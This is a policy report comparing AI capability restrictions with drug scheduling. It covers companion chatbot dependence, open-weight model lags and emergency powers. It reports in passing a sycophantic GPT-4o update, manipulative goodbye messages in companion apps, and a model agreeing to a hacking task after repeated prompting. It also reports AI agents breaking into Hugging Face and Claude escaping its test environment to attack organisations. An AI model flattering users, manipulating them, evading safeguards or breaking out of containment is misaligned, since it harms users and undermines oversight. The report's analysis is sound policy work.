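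### How the episode differs from drug reclassification

The government acted when Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, based on a demonstration of what might go wrong, whereas amphetamine was sold for about four decades and made many people dependent before it entered Schedule II. Congress had wanted drug regulators to be able to act early too, but hearings and a lawsuit delayed the controls on Valium for years.

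Commerce avoided such delays because, unlike the Attorney General when rescheduling a drug, it did not have to offer a hearing first. Kessler said that Commerce did not even need a review by other departments before sending its letter. Skipping these steps let the government act within hours, but it also left Anthropic with no formal chance to contest the evidence beforehand.

The order cut off every user within hours, which no drug rule could do. Commerce reversed it in under three weeks, while amphetamine is still in Schedule II after more than fifty years. A manufacturer cannot easily remove amphetamine's addictive effect and keep the effect patients want, but Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 and put the same model back on sale. Fable 5's withdrawal was therefore closer to a recall for repairs than to a lasting reclassification. Mythos 5 came closer to reclassification between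 June 26 and June 30, when it was legally available only to users on a government list.

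## What has been done about chatbots that users come to depend on?

The government forced Fable 5 offline because of what an attacker might do with it. Ordinary use of a chatbot can also gradually harm the user, and of the harms from AI, this is the most similar to dependence on barbiturates or amphetamines. The user usually likes the product, and it is hard to say when the harm began.

A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant and remembers earlier conversations. Replika and Character.AI are built for this, and many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, of whom 33 percent had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93 percent of all respondents had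 at least one strong friendship in person. The survey can't show whether chatbots made people lonelier or whether they turned to chatbots because they were already lonely.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

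By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The researchers could not attribute either change to the chatbot, because every group used one and the season or holidays might have caused them.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The link was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone who had a bad month may still have talked more because of it.

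The random assignment gives better evidence about design. For the same amount of use, people assigned the expressive voice were less dependent than people assigned text. Those assigned personal topics were a little lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. These comparisons are still imperfect, because people talked to the expressive voice for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), and adjusting for time leaves out any harm from the extra use. The results are also hard to apply to heavy users, because participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, the highest was 28, and 71.5 percent had never used a companion chatbot.

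A newer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users who had chosen a companion for themselves, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. At the second survey, heavier users tended to spend less time with people in person and have lower well-being.

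The researchers conclude that reduced contact with people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but their estimates only modestly support this. Using a chatbot one standard deviation more intensively (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) was associated with well-being 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact and 0.06 lower apart from it, though the second figure was not statistically significant. Both associations are small. The second survey also measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so people who were already withdrawing from friends may have turned to the chatbot afterwards. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not take part in the second survey.

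The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some studies that link heavy use of companion chatbots to loneliness and others in which chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect. It also notes that people's existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. It is therefore unclear how much of the loneliness among heavy users is caused by the chatbots.

### Is it addiction?

Some chatbot users could fit Harris Isbell's definition of addiction as compulsive use that harms the user or society, though nobody is physically dependent on a chatbot.

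The best evidence against the label is a randomised trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Many regular users also manage to stop. About a quarter of the people in Zhang and colleagues' second survey had given up Character.AI. But the trial assigned people a companion whether or not they wanted one, so it may have included few of the people most likely to become attached. Barbiturates, too, were restricted even though most people who took them as prescribed did not become addicted.

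There is better evidence that companies try to make it hard for users to leave. The same paper describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. These messages significantly increased how long people kept chatting, which is a reason to regulate the design whether or not "addiction" is the right word.

### The flattering update

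In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer an agreeable answer. Together with other changes, the new signal probably weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

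The update passed its checks before release, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and the company trusted their reaction. Asking users whether they like a product is an especially poor way to detect a harm that feels pleasant, and Smith, Kline and French's safety study of amphetamine had a similar weakness.

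OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release. OpenAI's account gives no figures on how many people the update harmed, so its effect and the benefit of withdrawing it are unknown.

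### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied their posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). One user who had named the chatbot Hugh wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Of nearly 1,500 posts from the week of the removal, 22 percent described the model as a companion, according to the Free Press Journal. The people who posted were probably more attached to the model than most ChatGPT users, so the figure can't be applied to users in general.

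OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models let people adjust the chatbot's warmth. But 0.1 percent is 100,000 people out of every 100 million users, and free users could no longer choose GPT-4o at all.

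Just before GPT-4o was retired, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were looking for a substitute.

OpenAI said it withdrew the chatbot because few people used it and better replacements were available. It did not cite dependence, so the withdrawal was not a reclassification in response to harm. But it showed how people react when a company withdraws a chatbot they are attached to.

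### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI did restrict its product because of reported harm. Families had sued the company, and lawmakers put pressure on it after a 14-year-old user died by suicide. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, then gradually less, according to Fortune (2025). Minors could still make videos, stories and other content with its characters. The company also introduced a system to estimate or verify users' ages.

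The gradual limit resembles the way doctors reduced a barbiturate patient's dose, although it lasted only four weeks and was the same for everyone.

The ban depends on age checks, and there is little evidence on how well they work. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes enforcement as weak and reports anecdotally that minors still got in, but does not establish how many. There are also no good figures on how many teenagers moved to other chatbots, or on whether those who stopped were better off.

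Checks strict enough to work can also drive people away. One person quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, left a platform that asked to verify their face because they worried about privacy and hacking. Other users wanted sexual content kept from minors but thought a total ban would also take away comfort and creative play.

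### What sudden withdrawal does

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that people used as a companion. In half of them, the company acted at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. In 20, the company did not give adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations.

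For 19 of these cases, the researchers had enough data to compare Reddit posts from the 90 days before the change with those from the two weeks after it began. They used software to detect signs of distress in about 7 million posts and comments from communities devoted to the chatbots. To account for wider trends, they also tracked three unrelated communities, including one about films and one about mental health.

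After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 percent, and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by about 12 percent. These increases are relative, so if 1 percent of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 1.1 percent would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1 percent fall to a 25 percent rise.

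The kind of change mattered more. When a company removed or sharply restricted something users relied on for their relationship with the chatbot, the odds of suicidal language were 46 percent higher than after milder changes (plausible range 10 to 91 percent). Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition. Several of these differences shrank over the following days.

This is the best available evidence that withdrawal can hurt users, but it has serious limits. The researchers measured language in whole communities, not the health of individuals. A change may bring upset people to a forum while contented ones stay away, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody felt worse. For changes that did not cut off access entirely, the researchers included only cases with a documented negative reaction, which probably makes the average effect look larger.

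Advance warning alone made no clear difference to the immediate reaction on Reddit. But Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending a conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal, recommends making changes gradually and briefly offering the old and new models together. That would be a small burden on a company if the old model is merely outdated, but if the model is dangerous, every extra week exposes more people to it.

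### The new laws

The first state law on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. By June 2026 twelve states had passed such laws, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), which names only eleven of them. All require chatbots to remind at least some users that they are talking to AI, usually every three hours, and to refer people who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services. Newer laws also regulate how companies design the chatbots.

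| Law | In force from | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | November 5, 2025 | Reminders and crisis referrals. Only the state attorney general can sue. |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Disclosure, safety and reporting duties. Individuals can sue. |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Also cover design and techniques that keep users engaged. Individuals can sue. |
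| New York's second law | January 1, 2027 | Bans a dozen chatbot features for users under 18. |

New York's second law, signed on October 28, 2026, comes closest to treating dependence as the harm. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companies may not let a chatbot build emotional dependency in a minor or pretend to be human, and that each violation can bring a penalty of up to $25,000. The law also forbids flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are vague, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A court could easily recognise a chatbot claiming to be human, but may struggle to tell encouragement from flattery.

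California added another law in September 2026 that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill, which is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

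Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed a package of online safety bills for children in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced rival proposals that cover chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless". Australia's eSafety Commissioner publishes advice on Character.AI's risks and age limit, which is closer to a warning label than a restriction.

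*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies have also sought wording in state laws that would exempt some of their key products. Many laws already exempt products whose main purpose is not companionship, including virtual assistants. These exemptions could leave a gap like the one for tranquilizers in the 1965 drug law, since people grieved for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

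### Age limits and prescriptions

An age limit works somewhat like a prescription rule, because the product stays on sale but access depends on who the user is. However, a prescriber has to consider whether the patient needs the drug, while an age check only establishes the user's age. An age limit therefore blocks a 17-year-old who uses a chatbot sensibly but not a 30-year-old who talks to it all night.

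Age is still a reasonable basis for restrictions, because children are less able to judge the risks and companies can apply an age rule without asking about anyone's mental health. But little of the evidence on dependence is specific to minors. The average participant in the OpenAI and MIT experiment was 40. Under many of the state laws, the main protections for adults are crisis referrals and a regular reminder that the chatbot is not human. People who mourned GPT-4o by name knew it was software, so a reminder would probably have changed little for them.

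Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age verification and blanket bans, which she considers ineffective policies copied from social media regulation. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parents can consider their own child's needs, as a doctor considers a patient's, but they may not know the child uses a chatbot, and some teenagers use one because they can't talk to their parents.

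It is too early to know whether any of these laws reduce dependence. The different start dates may help researchers find out by letting them compare young people in New York, Oregon and Washington with those in states without such rules, before and after January 2027. They would need to look for harm from the change as well as benefits, because New York's ban covers every minor from the same day, including those already attached to a chatbot, and companies had only two months after the signing to phase in the changes.

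## Can an AI capability be taken back once it has spread?

British pharmacies lost their supply of Methedrine in 1968, and within about a year the drug had almost disappeared from the streets. Amphetamines and barbiturates were physical products, mostly made in a limited number of legal factories. Inspectors could count the tablets on a pharmacy's shelf, and each tablet could be used only once, so a government that cut production could wait for the remaining stock to run out. This worked badly only where outsiders could make the drug themselves, as secret laboratories in Japan did with methamphetamine.

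AI has some of the same features. Few companies can train a leading model, and a hosted model stays on computers its maker controls, so Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. But none of this helps once a company has published a model's weights. According to Forkast, the weights of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, so an inspector can't detect copies by comparing stock with sales, as the FDA did to find missing pills.

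Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the controls it has over a hosted model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, put the cost of removing one leading Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing time. AISI's testers often didn't need to remove the safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, they asked again a few times and it complied.

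People like open weights partly because of this permanence. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and no company can change or retire the model it depends on. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the users who mourned its retirement could have kept using it.

### How far behind are the open models?

A restriction on a hosted model loses most of its effect once anyone can download a model that does the same thing. The time until then is therefore a rough measure of the restriction's benefit.

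Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between closed and open-weight models in days. For each major open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. No open model had beaten it by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Earlier flagship open-weight releases were mostly two to six months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

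Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the index. No publicly available closed model reached that level until Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, at the start of September. Even if the Commerce Department had never let Fable 5 return, anyone with enough hardware could have run a model with a higher general score than Fable 5's by November 4, less than five months after the order. This assumes that Moonshot would have made the same progress without Fable 5 on the market.

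Hacking ability can differ from general ability, and other researchers have measured both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, including Barry's estimate for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task each kind of model can handle. AISI tested models on short hacking exercises and on a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

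| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking exercises | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
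| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because their developers train with those tests in mind. For hacking, six months is probably a better estimate of the gap than three. The gap may be shrinking, though, since it was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models released in the first nine months of 2025.

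The closest thing to a real test is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI company reported in September 2026, about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, that the newest open model from the Chinese firm Zhipu could build complete software exploits at a comparable level. The company presumably competes with Zhipu and had no obvious reason to overstate its model's ability. Writing an exploit is only one part of an attack, though. When British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on the simulated network, it got to step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

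How long a restriction delays the spread of a capability also depends on when it starts. If open models are six months behind and the government acts four months after a model goes on sale, the restriction gains only about two months. A company gains more time by holding a model back before release, because these studies measure the lag from a closed model's public release. A restriction gains no time if a competitor already offers the same capability, as Anthropic argued was the case with the Fable 5 flaw.

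### Weakening a model before publishing it

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous while it still had the only copy. The company had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

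Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent.

The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but this would matter little to an attacker who can try another flaw. The older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 percent, so the weakened model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's figure of 85.7 percent for a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Users could recover about half of the lost ability by downloading that model instead. People with the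 weights can also train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

Moonshot's defence is that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it adds nothing to what the most capable AI can do. This rule limits only relative danger, so it would let a company publish a model of any strength, provided that a closed model had reached that strength at least three months earlier. If every open developer followed it, closed models would keep a lead of at least three months, which is about the lead they have now.

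The experiment is still useful because few companies publish such comparisons. It suggests that hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

### Getting the models out of American companies

The two House committees' November 2026 report concerns American companies that have built Chinese open models into their products. The committees warned that removing the models from those products later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

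That estimate of "years" rests on an analogy with telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and ZTE endangered American networks, but small carriers went on buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. For AI models, the committees write of "months of work". IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the most concrete evidence, from the delivery company DoorDash, which had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, would take six months, but it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. "Years" therefore looks too long for a single company, though it may be realistic for the whole economy if nobody knows where the models are in use.

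Finding the companies that use Chinese models is the harder part. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so there were no sales to trace. The programming company Anysphere sold a model under its own name that it had built on one of Moonshot's. This became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would serve some of the same purposes as the transaction records that Congress required for pills in 1965.

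But even a perfect list would cover only companies willing to fill it in. DoorDash is the sort of legal, visible supplier that Smart found easiest to regulate, unlike a criminal with the same weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing new models, but it would not have affected copies already abroad.

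### How users get round a restriction

The easiest way around a restriction is to use another company's service. For a business, this can be a routine decision about price and quality. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash was giving simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, after its researchers found that both that model and Fable 5 beat the Anthropic models it had relied on, at lower cost. Someone whose request is blocked can send just that request elsewhere and keep their usual model for everything else. Most people can switch AI services by typing into a different window, whereas patients who moved from barbiturates to tranquilizers had to get used to a new drug. Switching is harder for firms that have built a product around one model and for people attached to a particular chatbot.

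Attackers have the same choice. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers taking free software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences and connecting it to an AI model that plans and carries out the steps. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The agency pointed to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" as the source of the AI models.

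A reseller gets accounts with an AI company and sells access to its API, the connection through which other software sends requests to a hosted model. The company sees the reseller's account but not the person behind the request. This closely resembles drug diversion, in which a legal product reaches people who are not supposed to have it. Unlike a wholesaler that has already shipped its pills, an AI company can still cut off a reseller's account when it finds one. The reseller then needs another account, which is often little more than a nuisance and an expense.

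Cutting off accounts doesn't help against someone running an open model. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, restricting American hosted models would have made no difference.

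A third party can also reproduce a restricted capability by distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers distilled American models using fake accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

Distillation is some reason to restrict hosted models, because a developer can copy only the answers it receives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at writing exploits. This would make sense if safeguards had blocked most of the hacking answers but let through ordinary programming ones. It might also help explain why open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. If so, a good classifier would slow down imitators as well as attackers, and the restriction would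 delay the spread of hacking ability for longer than the average lag suggests.

But Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro weakens this argument. Moonshot says the model's hacking skill came from security material and exercises in its training. Blocking access to American models' answers may delay a company like that, but it can evidently develop most of the skill without them.

### Is a delay worth having?

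AISI calls the lag preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. If a restriction delays attackers by six months, a bank that needs two months to find and repair its flaws finishes four months before they get the model. A hospital that needs nine months is exposed for three months instead of nine.

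There is good evidence that some defenders use the time to look for flaws. The organisations with early access to Mythos found thousands of them within weeks. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that NCSC official Paul Chichester described the British government finding vulnerabilities that "would have taken weeks or months to find". Britain is also planning Cyber Shield, a national system in which AI agents would help find and reduce risks, but ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes it as still in development.

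Finding a flaw protects users only once the repair reaches their computers. Firefox's developers publish repairs in the browser's source code before they send out the update, so an attacker can read a repair and work out what was wrong. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The victim would only have had to click once. So defenders who find many flaws early may also give attackers many clues, unless they deliver the repairs quickly.

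The NCSC's account suggests that many organisations have not used the time at all. None of the weaknesses in the recent attacks was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. An organisation that left an old password or an unprotected connection in place for years probably wouldn't have removed it with another six months' notice. The agency also found that the tools made attackers faster and more persistent but gave them no new abilities, so withholding the strongest models from the public might not have prevented many of these attacks. David Chismon, one of the agency's technical chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable.

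People also disagree about which defenders a restriction leaves out. The AI platform Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals, but Hugging Face's experience shows that a defender can need a capable model during an attack, when it has no time to apply for access to a restricted one.

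Delay therefore seems to help most with software that one company maintains for millions of people and updates automatically, such as a browser or a phone's operating system, because a few months' work by one team can protect all of them. It helps much less where thousands of hospitals, councils and small firms each have to repair their own systems. Nobody has yet shown what share of the flaws that Mythos found were repaired on users' machines by September, which would be the best measure of how much those five months helped.

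### Could computing power work like a production quota?

Hardware is the part of AI that most resembles a drug supply. Leading models need large numbers of specialised chips for training and for answering requests. Few companies can make the best chips, officials can count them, and the chips eventually wear out. A government could in principle cap the supply, as the Attorney General capped the kilograms of amphetamine that companies could make each year.

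American controls on selling advanced chips to China are a partial test of whether limiting hardware can contain an AI capability. A congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, concluded that China's open models allow it to "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", according to The News. Chinese companies are still no more than several months behind, though the lag might have been shorter without the controls. Some restricted chips may also be reaching them. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin reports. The controls also don't restrict American open models such as Amazon's Ergo.

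A quota on chips would also be much blunter than one on a drug. Officials setting a quota for amphetamine could at least try to estimate how much the country's patients needed. But the same chip can be used to translate letters or attack a bank, so officials would have to ration all AI use to limit the dangerous uses, which need surprisingly little computing. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are list prices, which may not reflect what the computing costs, and the cheapest model was also weaker at the task. Still, a cap low enough to prevent someone from spending $46 would also stop nearly every legitimate use.

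Limits on training look more practical than limits on running models, because training takes far more chips in one place. They could slow the arrival of new open models, so that restricting a hosted model would limit access to a capability for longer. They can't affect a model whose weights are already public.

For those models, only whoever rents out the machines can still control use. Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, so most people who want to run it need a data centre, and its owner could check customers or refuse them. This works only while the capability requires such a large model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best AI within a year or less, after which a user no longer needs to rent a machine to get that performance.

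## Who would reclassify an AI capability, and on what evidence?

If open models catch up with a restricted model in about six months, a regulator who takes a year to decide will be too late. To act in time and still decide well, a government needs incident reports, a test for when a capability belongs in a stricter class, and a body with legal authority to reclassify it. It also needs a provisional power for emergencies and a way for the company to contest the decision and get its product back on sale. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, export law let it act quickly, but it had very little else on this list.

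### Emergency scheduling of drugs

In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General place a drug in Schedule I temporarily to "avoid imminent hazards to public safety", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*. The DEA, which uses this power on the Attorney General's behalf, has to consider only three of the usual eight factors: the drug's history and current pattern of abuse; the scope, duration and significance of that abuse; and the risk to public health. It can skip the health department's scientific evaluation, but the regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires 30 days' notice before an order takes effect.

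An emergency order originally lasted one year, plus six months if the DEA had started the ordinary procedure, according to an agency text that DRCNet reposted. The DEA's *Congress Agrees To Add 26 Synthetic Drugs To Controlled Substances Act* (2012) reports that Congress doubled the maximum to 36 months in 2012. An order can now last two years, with a third year in some circumstances.

The DEA's emergency power let it restrict MDMA, the drug sold as ecstasy, more than a year before ordinary scheduling took effect. The agency proposed ordinary scheduling in July 1984, and the change took effect more than two years later, in November 1986. It published an emergency order on May 31, 1985, which took effect on July 1. These dates come from the DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2024), which lists every change since 1971.

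The same list shows that the DEA used emergency orders on 26 substances between 1985 and 2004, and that 23 of those ended up in Schedule I permanently. Two orders expired with nothing to replace them. The remaining substance, a stimulant-like chemical called TFMPP, left the schedules in March 2004 after 18 months of temporary control. One of the 23 was off the schedules for seven months because the DEA did not finish the ordinary procedure before the emergency order ran out.

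A rate of 23 out of 26 could mean that the DEA chose its targets well, or that a drug is hard to release once it is in Schedule I, where research on it becomes slower. We can't tell which from the list. But the TFMPP case suggests that a deadline has some value, since the DEA had to decide by a fixed date whether to control the drug and chose not to.

Congress can weaken a deadline by extending it. In December 2017, the DEA announced a temporary order on all "fentanyl-related substances", a class defined by chemical structure (DEA, 2017). Underground chemists had been slightly altering the fentanyl molecule to make versions that no schedule listed, and a class order covered even versions that nobody had made yet. Congress had extended the order ten times by 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

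The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that police encountered fewer of the unlisted versions after the class order, but did not determine why. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the substances, though researchers complained about how long approval took. A class order also covers some substances whose medical uses or risks nobody knows. An AI regulator would also have to choose between restricting one named model, which a competitor can soon match, and restricting every model with a certain capability, including some that may be harmless.

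The DEA's emergency scheduling power would need to change to work for AI. It can only place a drug in Schedule I, so it can't restrict a product while keeping it available to the people who need it. For the same reason, the DEA can't use it on a medicine like amphetamine, which is already scheduled and has FDA approval. A hosted model with millions of legitimate users is much more like amphetamine than like a new street drug.

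The timing is also wrong for AI. Suppose an AI regulator had the same terms, a month's notice and a two-year order, and gave notice on the day a model went on sale. If open models matched the capability six months after the release, the order would withhold it from attackers for five months. For the remaining 19 months, it would mainly affect people who kept using the hosted model. An emergency power for AI therefore has to start and end much sooner than the drug version.

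Finally, the 1984 law bars courts from reviewing a temporary order directly. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the power to issue such orders but noted that a defendant could still challenge an order when prosecuted under it. This is little help to a company that wants to keep selling a product but will not break the law to get a hearing.

### What the European Union can do

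The European Union already has a law for this purpose. *Article 93* of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

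The power came into force on August 2, 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access as well.

The Commission had not used Article 93 against any model by early December 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. They went to more than 30 companies, most of them not yet in informal contact with the office. On September 11, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall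 AI models" in extreme cases.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models during the summer. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and both companies' models broke out during tests.

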